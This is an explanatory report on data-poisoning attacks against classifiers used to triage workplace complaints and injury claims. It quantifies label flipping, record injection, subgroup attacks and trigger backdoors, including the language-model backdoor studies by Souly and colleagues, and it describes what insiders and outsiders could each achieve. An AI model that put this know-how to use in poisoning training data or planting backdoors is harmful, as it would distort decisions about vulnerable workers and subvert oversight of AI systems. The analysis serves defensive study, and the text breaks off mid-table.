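The main types of poisoning differ in what they change in the fit. The table applies each to the 40-record pattern.

| Type | What it changes | Records needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | The labels of existing records, with leverage unchanged | 11 |
| Injected records | The number of matching records and their average label | 21 |
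| Near-duplicates | The same, with all the added weight on nearly identical features | 21, if the model sees identical features |
| Trigger | The coefficient of a phrase or value that genuine records rarely contain | Depends on the model, not on the 40 records |

Flipping 11 upheld labels to "unfounded" leaves 19 upheld out of 40, a score of 0.475. Injection takes nearly twice as many records because the fakes have to outweigh the genuine upheld complaints, which stay in the archive. For a pattern that starts above the threshold t, the number of flips needed is roughly t times the number of injected fakes, so the gap is wider at low thresholds. Flipping also erases the original outcome, so an organisation needs a separate record of that outcome to undo it, whereas it can delete any injected fakes it finds.

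Even fewer flipped labels can change the output of a linear model with many features. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, looked for the smallest number of label changes that would allow a linear classifier to give one chosen case a different class. In a dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough for a test image of a 0 to be classified as a 4. This is a best case for the attacker, because it means only that some linear classifier fits the altered labels and gives the wrong answer. A particular training method might produce a different classifier.

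Whether two records are near-duplicates depends on which features the model uses. If it uses only site, shift and type, the 21 fakes are exact copies even if each describes a different incident. A text classifier also uses the wording, so copies of a single letter mostly affect how the model scores that letter's phrases and have less effect on a genuine complaint worded differently. Each copy also lowers the score by less than the one before, from 0.018 for the first fake to 0.008 for the twenty-first. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) explains that a cluster still has an advantage over scattered records, because a model that fits one record in a tight group fits the others too.

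Near-duplicates carry extra weight in the same way whether someone planted them to poison the data or they arose innocently, such as when ten colleagues file the same true complaint about the same supervisor or two systems each store a copy of one complaint.

If a trigger phrase appears in no genuine complaint, the poisoned records are the only ones that determine its coefficient. Developers usually limit coefficients by regularisation, a penalty on large values. In least squares, a penalty of strength λ works like λ extra records that pull the coefficient towards zero. If the other coefficients stay fixed, k poisoned records move the score of a case containing the phrase k/(k + λ) of the way from its original value to the label the attacker wants. With a penalty of 1, three records move it three quarters of the way. Cases without the phrase keep almost the same scores.

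The phrase must also appear in the case the attacker wants to affect. This is easy if the attacker wants a favourable score for their own claim, but harder if the target is another person's complaint, which the attacker does not write. A case handler could enter a chosen value in a coded field, but an outsider would have to guess words the complainant is likely to use. If genuine complaints already contain those words, the fakes compete with them again, and the attack becomes ordinary injection.

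### Why overall accuracy can stay the same

Before the poisoning, the example classifier escalates every complaint in the pattern. If the 40 genuine records are typical of future complaints, it classifies 30 out of every 40 correctly. After the poisoning, it escalates none and classifies only 10 out of 40 correctly. Its accuracy on the pattern falls from 75% to 25%, but this adds only 20 errors across 10,000 genuine cases, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If the employer measures an overall accuracy of about 85% on 2,000 test cases, random sampling of those cases alone gives the figure a standard error of about 0.8 points, four times the effect of the attack.

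The AUC also gives little warning. If investigators upheld 3,000 of the 10,000 complaints, only about 1.1% of all pairs of an upheld and an unfounded complaint include a case from the pattern. Even if every such pair went from the right order to the wrong one, the AUC would fall by only about 0.011. The actual fall would probably be smaller, because a pair can change order only if the other complaint's score lies between the pattern's old and new scores.

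If the test cases come from the poisoned archive, the poisoned model can even score higher than the old one. The archive now has 61 records that fit the pattern, of which 31 are unfounded. The old model would escalate all 61 and classify 30 correctly, while the new model would escalate none and classify 31 correctly.

Zhao and colleagues describe research on "subpopulation" attacks, which aim to lower a model's performance on one group while preserving it on the rest. They also say that large neural networks can memorise poisoned records with little loss of accuracy on clean ones. In the linear model with shared coefficients, by contrast, the 148 fakes would shift scores for hundreds of complaints outside the pattern, and some of the errors might appear in the overall figures.

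## How many records does it take to change one decision?

A single false record can be enough if it copies the features of the target case and carries the opposite label. In the most direct test so far, adding one such copy reversed the target's prediction nearly every time in a random forest, between half and two thirds of the time in three other models, and hardly ever in a logistic regression. Attackers who do not know the target's features, or cannot choose the label, need more records. None of the experiments below used real complaints or injury claims, so the numbers are only a guide.

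### One copy with the wrong label

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested the attack on 30 public datasets, each with two possible labels. He drew at most 3,000 rows from each dataset. The models learned from at most 2,400 labelled rows per dataset, and from 432 in the smallest. He picked 1,480 other rows across the datasets as targets. For each target, he overwrote between one and five randomly chosen labelled rows with exact copies of the target that carried the wrong label. Five copies made up at most 1.2% of a dataset's labelled rows.

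Two of the five models, TabICL and TabPFN, are tabular foundation models, which take the labelled rows as input when they make a prediction. Alparslan trained the other three, a logistic regression, a random forest and CatBoost, from scratch on each poisoned set. The random forest averages 100 decision trees, while CatBoost builds its trees one after another so that each corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The table shows the share of each model's correct predictions that became wrong, averaged over the 30 datasets.

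| Model | AUC without attack | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.922 | 98.7% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| TabPFN | 0.962 | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| TabICL | 0.958 | 53% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 0.930 | 52% | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 0.885 | 1.8% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

The wrong label on the copies caused these reversals. In a control run, Alparslan put the same copies in the same places with the true label, and only one target went from right to wrong across all models, datasets and numbers of copies. A single correctly labelled copy corrected 79% of TabICL's mistakes and 84% of TabPFN's.

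The poisoning also had little effect beyond the target. Alparslan reports that, for the two foundation models, the AUC on the other test rows changed by at most 0.001 when averaged over the datasets. The largest change on any one dataset was about 0.010, on credit-card data with very few rows of one class.

A genuine record identical to the target gave strong protection. Seventeen targets had at least one such duplicate, with the true label, among the labelled rows, and adding one false copy did not reverse the decision on any of them in either foundation model. Adding five false copies reversed decisions only on targets with three or fewer genuine duplicates. In the random forest, 16 targets withstood one false copy, and all of them had a genuine duplicate.

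These duplicates explain why the warehouse-style example in the previous section needed 21 fakes instead of one. In that example, 40 genuine complaints had the same features as the target, whereas almost all of Alparslan's targets were unique. A real classifier could be in either position, depending on how detailed its records are. If it uses only site, shift and type of complaint, most cases have many exact matches that the fakes must outweigh. With 96 data points per claim, as in icare's triage model, probably few claims match any other exactly, so a false copy would usually have no genuine duplicates to outweigh.

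### Why model types differ

The result for the random forest probably follows from its default settings, although Alparslan did not test this explanation. Each tree learns from a bootstrap sample of n random draws, with replacement, from the n labelled rows. The chance that all n draws miss a given row is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, so the row enters about 63% of the samples. By default, each tree then keeps splitting its sample until every group contains only one label. If the sample includes the false copy, the copy falls into a group where every row has the wrong label. The target has identical features, so it goes into the same group.

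About 63 of the 100 trees therefore give the wrong answer, which is a majority whatever the other 37 predict. The number varies by chance, but the probability that 50 or fewer trees include the copy is below 1%. A genuine duplicate in the training data changes this result because no split can separate it from the false copy. The two are equally likely to enter a tree's sample, so their effects roughly cancel out, and the trees that contain neither can decide the outcome.

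If this explanation is right, a larger archive would not protect such a forest, because the 63% figure hardly changes as the number of records grows. Trees that had to keep at least 20 records in every group would be harder to mislead, because they would average the false copy with the other records in its group. So whether one false copy could reverse a score from icare's random forest depends on how finely its trees split the records.

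Each CatBoost tree stopped after six levels of splits, so it sorted the 2,400 rows into at most 64 groups. An average group held about 38 rows, so a tree could rarely isolate one copy. But CatBoost built 1,000 trees, and the later ones could keep correcting the model's error on the copy. This may be why a single copy still worked about half the time.

Logistic regression fits one coefficient per feature to all the rows, so a single row usually has little influence. One copy typically moved the predicted probability by only 0.003. Copies had more effect when the data had more features. On the 17 datasets with 12 features or fewer, five copies never reversed more than 6% of correct predictions. All six datasets on which five copies reversed more than 20% had at least 18 features. The highest figure, 56%, came from the credit-card data, where the models were trained on only four genuine examples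 of the rarer class, so five copies with that label outnumbered them.

These low figures probably do not apply to a logistic regression trained on complaint text, because it often has thousands of features. Logistic regression also has a drawback for tabular data, where it had the lowest average AUC of the five models.

The two foundation models failed in different ways. TabPFN predicts by averaging the labels of the labelled rows, giving more weight to rows it treats as similar to the new case. When one copy was enough to reverse a prediction, it received only 31% of the weight on average, but it also raised the weight of genuine rows with the wrong label from 11% to 45%. When there were three copies, they received 72% of the weight between them.

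TabICL represents each row internally as a vector, or list of numbers, and predicts a new case's label from its vector. The false copy rotated the target's vector towards the other class. Without the attack, about one of the 25 genuine rows nearest to the target had the wrong label, but for targets that one copy reversed, the number rose to about 21. Alparslan argues that faulty reasoning did not cause the errors in either model, because an exact copy is the closest evidence a single row can give and a model has no way to detect that the copy's label is false.

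Some database products let a foundation model read its labelled rows from a table that staff are still updating, so someone could add a false row just before a prediction and delete it right after. The organisation can prevent this attack by choosing a fixed set of labelled rows in advance and using it for every prediction.

### How far these figures apply

The averages in the table hide large differences between datasets. One copy reversed none of TabICL's correct predictions on Pulsar-Dataset and puma8NH, but all of them on eeg-eye-state and ozone-level-8hr. On a dataset called credit, one copy reversed 3% of TabICL's predictions, 15% of TabPFN's, 20% of CatBoost's and all of the random forest's. Three copies reversed 90% of TabICL's, 73% of TabPFN's and 85% of CatBoost's.

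TabICL and TabPFN tended to be vulnerable on the same datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.80. CatBoost's correlations with the two models were only 0.10 and 0.21. An insurer that tested CatBoost on its own claims would therefore learn little about how TabPFN would behave on the same claims, even though CatBoost and TabPFN have similar averages.

Alparslan used only numerical features, while claims tables also contain codes for things like the injured body part or the employer. He chose datasets on which both foundation models already performed well, and he ran every model at its default settings. He notes that trained models with stronger regularisation might be harder to reverse. The study is a preprint by a single author, and it uses tables far smaller than the 590,000 past cases behind the federal workers' compensation model. It also tests only exact copies, so it does not show how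 quickly the effect fades when a false record only resembles the target. Exact copies are the easiest false records to find, because a check for duplicates of the new case would reveal them.

### Bounds for linear classifiers

Gupta and colleagues found the two label changes that could make a classifier read a handwritten 0 as a 4 while searching 15 datasets for the smallest number of label changes needed to change a prediction. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every dataset, and they calculate a lower and an upper bound instead.

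To find the upper bound, the researchers add copies of the target with the wanted label until the copies outnumber the original records by one. They train a classifier on the result and count the original records it gets wrong. If exactly those records' labels were changed, the classifier would fit all the data, so the minimum number of changes needed cannot be higher than that count. The average upper bound ranged from 11 of 1,404 labels (about 1%) for handwritten digits to 3,548 of 11,200 (just under 32%) for loan applications.

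A working attack may require changing far fewer records than the loan figure, so the classifier may be less robust than it looks. Gupta and colleagues require the classifier to fit every label, so their bound grows with ordinary noise in the data. If the best linear model for loans gets a quarter of the training records wrong before any attack, those 2,800 records already count as changes, although an attacker who only needs to move one applicant across the threshold could leave them alone. Adding thousands of copies is also a crude way to find a suitable classifier, and a different one might disagree with far fewer labels.

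Gupta and colleagues compared their results with a method by Yang, Xu and Yu that has access to the target model and uses influence functions to choose which labels to change. On the loan data, that method succeeded in 60% of cases, with an average of 42 label changes. Those cases may have been the easier ones. The two methods may also have used different amounts of loan data. Gupta and colleagues report a second average that counts each of the method's failures as the size of the training set, and the published figure is only consistent with a set of about 25,000 records.

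A text dataset of 6,920 sentences labelled by sentiment gives a cleaner comparison. The rival method found an answer for nearly every case, with an average of 67 label changes (about 1% of the labels) against an upper bound of 1,758 (about 25%).

A small set of label changes may also fail to change the decision. Gupta and colleagues made the changes behind their upper bounds and retrained the classifiers. The target got the intended class 93% of the time for loans but only 17% of the time for digits, where the bound was lowest. The rival method's changes worked 46% of the time for loans and 61% for the sentiment data. An organisation should therefore not treat either figure as the number of false labels it can tolerate. Of these checks, only retraining with the changed labels shows whether a particular decision would have been different.

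Gupta and colleagues also suggest using the calculation to contest decisions. A rejected applicant could ask which few labels the outcome might depend on and challenge any that are wrong. For a denied injury claim, the calculation would identify specific past cases to re-examine.

### Some cases are much easier to change than others

An average success rate is a poor guide to any one person's risk. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, attacked an image classifier by altering 1% of its 50,000 training images. The changes were too small for a person to notice, and all the labels stayed correct. The researchers tried to make the classifier misclassify each of 100 aeroplane pictures as each of the nine other classes, and repeated every attack eight times.

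The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but 59% succeeded in every trial and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. Altering more images did not always help with the difficult targets. In a separate test on ten of them, raising the share of altered images from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%.

Xu and colleagues looked for ways to predict which targets are vulnerable without running an attack. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy, is how often a model classifies a case correctly during training. They trained the classifier on clean data 100 times, checked its prediction for each image after each of 40 passes through the data, and calculated the share of correct predictions. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 aeroplane pictures with the highest values and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest.

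The finished model's confidence did not reliably indicate how vulnerable a classification was to poisoning. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of images, and the model's average confidence was above 99.8% in each group. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time in one group and 91% in the other. If complaint classifiers behave similarly, a decision may be vulnerable even when its score is far from the threshold.

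An employer could not calculate ergodic prediction accuracy for a new complaint, because the complaint has no true label yet. Xu and colleagues offer a version that doesn't need one, the dominant prediction score, which is the share of predictions that match the most common one. An employer could retrain its classifier many times on its existing records and send a complaint to a person if the predicted class kept changing.

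Two further measures estimate how hard it is to push a case into a particular wrong class. The first, the poisoning distance, is how far a clean model's parameters must move, in a single step in the direction that favours the wrong class, to change the prediction. The second is a lower bound on the share of training data that must be poisoned to produce that adjusted model. These measures help most when there are many classes, since a classifier that chooses only between "escalate" and "do not escalate" has just one wrong answer for each case.

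These measures are better at separating extremes than at ranking ordinary cases. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplane pictures, the correlation between ergodic prediction accuracy and attack success was only −0.14 for the main attack, although it was −0.51 for another. On a harder dataset with 200 classes and 500 images in each, the measure sometimes ranked images in the wrong order. In one test, attacks succeeded on 66% of the images rated safest and 25% of those rated most vulnerable. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, meaning that the model had not learned the classes well enough for its predictions to become stable. A classifier for rare types of complaint could have the same problem.

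Alparslan found a similar difference between targets in tabular data. Before the attack, TabPFN placed 11% of its weight on rows with the wrong label for targets that one copy later reversed, and 3% for targets that one copy did not reverse.

### What a case handler, an outsider and a stranger could do

A case handler is in the best position to change one decision, because they can see the features of one case and set the label on another. If the classifier resembles Alparslan's random forest, CatBoost or foundation models and the case has no genuine duplicate, one to three false records that copy its features could be enough. Alparslan considers this easiest for someone who records outcomes and also submits their own application. With a trained model, the handler must know the target case's features in advance and add the false records in time for the last retraining before the case is scored.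 With a foundation model that reads a live table, they can wait until the case arrives.

A handler could also use a trigger. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on records of network traffic, with TabICL and an earlier version of TabPFN. They put an extreme value into a few fields of 10 of 2,000 labelled rows and marked those rows as harmless. On one dataset, TabPFN then classified 96% of malicious traffic with the same value as harmless, and TabICL more than 99%. Accuracy on ordinary traffic barely changed, even with many more poisoned rows. In a claims system, a trigger would let a handler influence any later case whose fields they could edit. The trigger value in the study was ten standard deviations from the mean, so it would be conspicuous in a real table.

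An outside complainant cannot set the label, but can submit an invented report that an investigator correctly closes as unfounded. If the report's recorded features match those of a colleague's genuine complaint, it can work like one of Alparslan's false copies. If the classifier uses only a few features, an outsider can match them all, but many genuine complaints will share them too, so the number of fakes needed rises towards the 21 in the earlier example or beyond. If it uses dozens, one exact match might be enough, but an outsider is unlikely to know or control them all.

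The closest evidence on outsiders attacking a text classifier is still the spam-filter test by Nelson and colleagues, which used 300 attack emails. Xu and colleagues also did not change the labels, but their attacker knew the training data and the model's design, and altered 500 images. On this evidence, an outsider trying to lower one written complaint's score probably needs dozens or hundreds of reports. This estimate is rough because neither experiment involved complaints.

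A claimant who wants to help their own future claim knows most of its features. They would need to get similar false claims into the training data with an "accepted" label, which is most plausible for small claims that the insurer pays without review.

An attacker who does not know the target case cannot tell which record to copy, and scattered errors have little effect. When Nassiri and colleagues labelled some malicious traffic as harmless, accuracy on one dataset stayed above 99% for both foundation models with up to 10% of the labels wrong. They also chose genuine, correctly labelled rows that lay close to the other class, and found no systematic loss of accuracy even when these made up 20% of the labelled data. Both datasets were easy to classify, and the researchers measured overall accuracy, so some individual predictions may still have changed, but an attacker who does not know the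 case could not choose which ones. To reach a particular person, such an attacker would have to lower the scores of a whole type of complaint, such as unpaid overtime on the night shift, which would affect everyone else who made that complaint.

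## How many records does it take to change many decisions?

An attacker who wants to lower a classifier's accuracy on all kinds of cases usually needs a large share of the training data, often 10% or more. Damaging the scores of one group takes roughly as many false records as the group has genuine ones. Planting a backdoor can take ten records or even one, and that number seems to depend little on the size of the training data.

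These attacks need such different numbers of false records because those records have to outweigh different numbers of genuine ones. In the earlier example of a simple classifier, lowering a score from 0.75 to below 0.5 took more than half as many fake complaints labelled unfounded as there were genuine matching complaints, or 21 fakes for 40 complaints. To do the same to every complaint in an archive of 10,000 that all score 0.75, the attacker needs more than 5,000 fakes. A trigger appears in no genuine record, so the poisoned records that contain it have no genuine ones to outweigh.

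### General damage

Zhao and colleagues call poisoning "untargeted" when it aims to make a model less useful for all its legitimate tasks. The dictionary attack by Nelson and colleagues (2008) is an early example. The attack emails were only about 1% of the total, but they were so long that they supplied most of the words the filter learned from.

Other general attacks have needed more records. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) write in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that such attacks usually need a relatively large fraction of the training data, such as 10% or 20%. They are referring to attacks such as the one Biggio and colleagues published in 2012 against support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. That attack also assumed that the attacker knew the training data, the model's design and its fitted parameters, and few people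 outside an insurer's data team would know all three.

Linear models trained on some datasets withstand the best known poisoning attacks without any defence. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) investigated why. They worked out the most damaging possible attack for data that follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. They proved that linear models can be robust if the two classes lie far apart, the records within each class vary little, and the poisoned records can take only a small range of values.

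A small calculation shows why the distance between classes matters. Suppose a classifier uses one feature, half the complaints are upheld, and the feature follows a bell curve in each class. The best boundary is midway between the two class averages. Now suppose poisoning moves the boundary one standard deviation towards the upheld complaints.

| Distance between the class averages | Errors on upheld complaints | Errors on all complaints |
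|---|---|---|
| 6 standard deviations | 0.1% → 2.3% | 0.1% → 1.1% |
| 1 standard deviation | 31% → 69% | 31% → 38% |

The same shift does far more harm when the classes overlap, as in the second row, where the AUC was 0.76 before the attack. Complaint and claim data probably resemble that row more than the first, since upheld and unfounded complaints can look much alike when they arrive. The first models in the South Australian project predicted outcomes poorly, which also suggests overlap. The condition on permitted values is more encouraging, at least for intake forms that use menus instead of free-text boxes, because menus restrict what a false record can contain and free text hardly does.

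In the most recent test of general damage, Nassiri and colleagues flipped labels in two network traffic datasets that were easy to classify. At the highest poison fraction, 20%, TabPFN still classified 98.9% of test rows correctly on one dataset and 99.6% on the other. TabICL's accuracy fell to 88.2% and 86.9%, with standard deviations of six to seven percentage points between runs.

Before the attack, both models were more than 99% accurate on both datasets, even after Nassiri and colleagues had removed every feature that could separate the classes almost perfectly by itself. Suya and colleagues' proof covers only linear models, but a wide gap between the classes may have protected these models too. A complaint classifier that starts at 80% accuracy could lose more accuracy from the same share of wrong labels.

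Changing many decisions takes a large number of fake reports, but it is feasible where anyone can submit one. Utah's online form for bathroom complaints received more than 10,000 fakes, over twice the 5,000 in the calculation above, although that many are hard to overlook.

### Damage to one group

Jagielski and colleagues tried to make a classifier fail for one group of people while it kept working for everyone else. Their attacker could only add records, and could not see the training data or the fitted model. The attacker had a separate sample of similar data and, in most tests, knew the model's design. The researchers took members of the targeted group from the separate sample and added them to the training data with the wrong label. They expressed the limit on added records as a rate, the number allowed for each genuine group member in the training data.

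In one test, a small neural network used census-style information to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The dataset covered 48,843 people, and the model's accuracy was 83.7%. The researchers sorted people into 100 clusters by similarity and attacked the clusters with fake training records. With one fake per genuine record, accuracy in the five worst-hit clusters fell by an average of 34 percentage points, and with two it fell by 37. These clusters had about 45 genuine records each, so the attacks took roughly 45 to 90 fakes. At one fake per genuine record, accuracy outside the attacked cluster fell by only 1.4 points on average.

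The researchers also defined groups by education, race and gender. The five worst-hit groups then lost about 20 points at either rate.

Those averages overstate what an attacker could expect from a group chosen in advance, because Jagielski and colleagues picked out the worst-hit groups after seeing the results. A group with 45 training records may have only a handful of test records, and among 100 such groups a few will show a large drop partly by chance. This noise may partly explain why the largest loss for any group defined by education, race and gender shrank from 47 points to 25 when the researchers doubled the budget from one fake record per genuine record to two. They attribute such reversals to the way neural networks train, which may also contribute.

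Attacks on text needed more fake records. Jagielski and colleagues used 12,500 film reviews to train BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy in the five worst-hit clusters fell by 30 points when the researchers added two fakes per genuine record, or roughly 270 fakes per cluster, which is about 2% of all the reviews. When they retrained only the last layers of BERT, the same rate lowered accuracy in the worst-hit clusters by just 6 points. Attacks on image models also did more harm when all the layers were retrained. The researchers suggest that larger models may learn more boundaries specific to a subgroup. A linear model with a separate coefficient for each narrow pattern is easy to poison for a similar reason.

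The attack was much more effective when the attacker knew the model's design. On a set of 25,000 photographs, an attacker who knew the design and added one fake record for each genuine one lowered accuracy in the five worst-hit clusters by 62 percentage points. An attacker who formed the clusters with a different model lowered it by 16 points.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how many fake records an attacker needs when a classifier decides each group separately. If the training data contain n records in k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k of them. An attacker can copy that group's records with the opposite labels. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish the genuine half from the fake one, so in at least one of the two possible cases it has at most an even chance of learning the right label. For 10,000 complaints in 250 groups, 40 fakes are always enough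 to attack some group this way. Real models share information between groups, and in the experiments no group's accuracy fell to zero even at two fakes per genuine record.

An attack on a fixed list of cases also works better when the cases are alike. Jagielski and colleagues used an existing method, which alters 500 training images (1% of the data), to target 30 pictures at a time. It changed 7% of the predictions when the pictures were chosen at random from one class, and 13% when they came from one cluster.

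### Complaints from one site or one group of workers

Suppose a small depot has 45 complaints in its employer's archive, and investigators upheld three quarters of them. In the simple classifier, adding 23 fake complaints labelled unfounded would bring the depot's score below 0.5. The census experiment suggests that a neural network would take 45 to 90 fakes. For a depot with 450 complaints, either model would take ten times as many. Workers at small sites, on unusual shifts or in rare jobs are therefore the easiest to harm, and errors in their cases affect overall accuracy the least.

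An outsider could supply these fakes by filing invented complaints, which investigators would correctly close as unfounded. The resulting records would have the group's features but the opposite of its usual label, the combination Jagielski and colleagues used. This works only against a group whose complaints investigators usually uphold. If they already reject most complaints from the depot, more rejections would change little.

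The same attack can widen gaps between demographic groups. In the income data, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when there were two fake records for each genuine one. In a test of gender recognition from photographs of faces, accuracy for one group of Latino and Middle Eastern people fell from 100% to 60%. Building a model to satisfy fairness rules does not rule out poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues mention two other studies from about the same time, by Solans and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues, that attacked such models.

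Deleting race and nationality from the training table would not rule out an attack on a particular group either. The face model's only input was pixels, and the attack still affected groups defined by race and age. In a complaint archive, the site, shift, job title and language of the report can together identify much the same people. An attacker may also discriminate without intending to. Someone who wants complaints from one packing line ignored will mostly harm whichever group works on that line.

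### Backdoors from a single record

A trigger planted once can affect every later case that contains it. Jagielski and colleagues report that early backdoor attacks needed to poison 10% or 20% of the data. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single record can be enough. Earlier proofs for one record assumed the attacker knew all the training data. Their proof assumes the attacker knows only the range of the data, the number of training records, the model's design and some training settings.

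The argument is easiest to follow for a linear support vector machine. As in other linear models, the coefficients add up to a total, and here its sign decides the class. In training, each record that the model has not yet classified with enough margin pulls the coefficients towards its own features and label. The attacker's record is a combination of feature values unrelated to those in the genuine records, with the label the attacker wants. Let r be the length of this record, meaning the overall size of its feature values, and let R be the length of the longest genuine record. If the n genuine records overlap with the fake one by at most a small fraction τ, their combined pull against it is at most nτRr. The fake record's pull on itself is r². The fake must win if

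r² > nτRr + 1/C

where C is a training setting that determines how much errors count against large coefficients. If this holds, the coefficients cannot settle until the model classifies the fake record as the attacker wants, with a full margin. Adding a large enough multiple of the same feature values to any later case then brings that case into the attacker's class, whatever else it contains.

One record is still enough, but the condition depends on n, so the record must be more extreme when the archive is larger. With 10,000 genuine records and an overlap of at most 0.05, the fake would have to be about 500 times as long as the longest genuine record, and a form that accepts only sensible values would reject it.

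In practice, much smaller records worked. Peinemann and colleagues tested seven public datasets, each with 1,000 to 50,000 training records, using linear models on four and neural networks with three to five hidden layers on the others. One poisoned record was enough every time, and the models gave the attacker's label to every test case with the trigger. On three datasets, including one of word counts from emails, the poisoned record was no longer than the longest genuine one. An earlier version of the paper reports that accuracy fell from 82.9% to 81.8% on ordinary emails and from 92.5% to 92.4% on a dataset of phishing websites.

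Poisoning a linear model need not reduce its accuracy. If the genuine records never vary in the direction that the attacker uses, the poisoned model gives exactly the same predictions on genuine cases as a clean one. Peinemann and colleagues proved this and confirmed it by adding an empty column to the data.

To use this attack on a complaint system, an attacker needs to control the features and label of a training record, and then put the trigger into later cases. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether anyone would notice the poisoned record, which can be a strange combination of values even if its length is ordinary.

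### Triggers in tables

Nassiri and colleagues also planted a backdoor in tabular foundation models on their second dataset with 10 of 2,000 rows. TabPFN then classified all malicious traffic with the trigger as harmless, and TabICL did so for 99.7% of it. With 40 rows, the attack succeeded every time against both models on the first dataset as well. At least 92% of attacks succeeded whichever fields the researchers used for the trigger.

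Nassiri and colleagues also ran XGBoost, a widely used method similar to CatBoost, as a control trained on clean data. Its backdoor success rate of zero is therefore not evidence that it resists poisoning. They cite a study by Pleiter and colleagues that planted strong backdoors in XGBoost and in neural networks for tables, in one variant without changing any labels. They also cite CatBack, an attack that works on several types of model and on tables that mix numbers with categories. Claims data usually mix the two, so using a conventional model or a table full of codes may not protect an insurer.

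### 250 documents in a language model

The largest experiment on triggers used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so in the main runs every model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and gibberish. An attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

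The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents again mattered much more than the share.

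Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attacks succeeded at about the same rate once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples. The model needed more of these examples when they were packed densely into the same training steps. The researchers suspect that poisoned examples must appear in a certain number of separate steps.

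The tests closest to a complaint classifier involved fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the openly available model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

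Most of that extra clean data had nothing to do with the backdoor. The researchers included one harmful request with a refusal for every poisoned example, kept that ratio fixed, and increased only the number of harmless examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data do not weaken a trigger, but it did not test what would happen if the number of genuine examples that contradict the backdoor also grew a hundredfold.

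### Counts and percentages

An insurer that tolerates false records up to a fixed percentage allows more of them as its archive grows. In an archive of 590,000 cases, the size of the one behind the federal workers' compensation model, a limit of 0.1% would permit 590 false records. That is more than any successful trigger attack above used, and enough to overturn the scores of many small groups. A larger archive also tends to have more sources, which gives an attacker more places to add the same few records.

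Percentages are still useful for predicting general damage, because the fakes compete with the whole archive. For damage to one group, the fakes' share of that group's records matters. For triggers, the number of fakes is a better guide, though the evidence is uneven. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data widely, but Nassiri and colleagues always used 2,000 rows, so their result cannot show whether 10 poisoned rows would still be enough among 20,000.

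The figure of 250 applies only to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours might need more data. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. According to their review of earlier work, Wan and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples in fine-tuning to make a language model treat chosen phrases as negative. A complaint classifier that judges tone would do a similar task.

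### Why pretraining differs from training a complaint classifier

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in billions of pages, many from the public web. Nobody labels these pages, and anyone can publish one. A complaint classifier learns from closed cases, each submitted through an intake channel and labeled by an official. Getting 250 documents onto the web is much easier than getting 250 records with the labels an attacker wants into a claims archive.

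The 250 records would also be far more conspicuous in an archive of 10,000 complaints, where they would make up 2.5% of the data, roughly 15,000 times their share of the largest language model's training text. But a classifier has much less to learn. It only has to link a trigger with one of two labels, and the results with one and ten records suggest that this may take far fewer examples than learning to produce gibberish.

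When Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. But an employer that retrains its classifier on the full archive includes the poisoned records each time, so the backdoor can last as long as those records stay in the archive.

Many newer text classifiers start from a pretrained language model, so an attacker can plant a trigger in either the pretraining data or the employer's own archive. The employer controls only the archive. A backdoor from pretraining would come with the model, and the employer could not find it by checking its own case records.

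### Poison budgets compared

The table lists the main results by aim. "Points" are percentage points of accuracy, and group figures are averages over the five worst-hit clusters.

| Aim | Model and data | Budget | Result | What the attacker can do or know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | Spam filter, 10,000 emails | About 100 very long emails | Filter useless | Writes the emails, which correctly count as spam |
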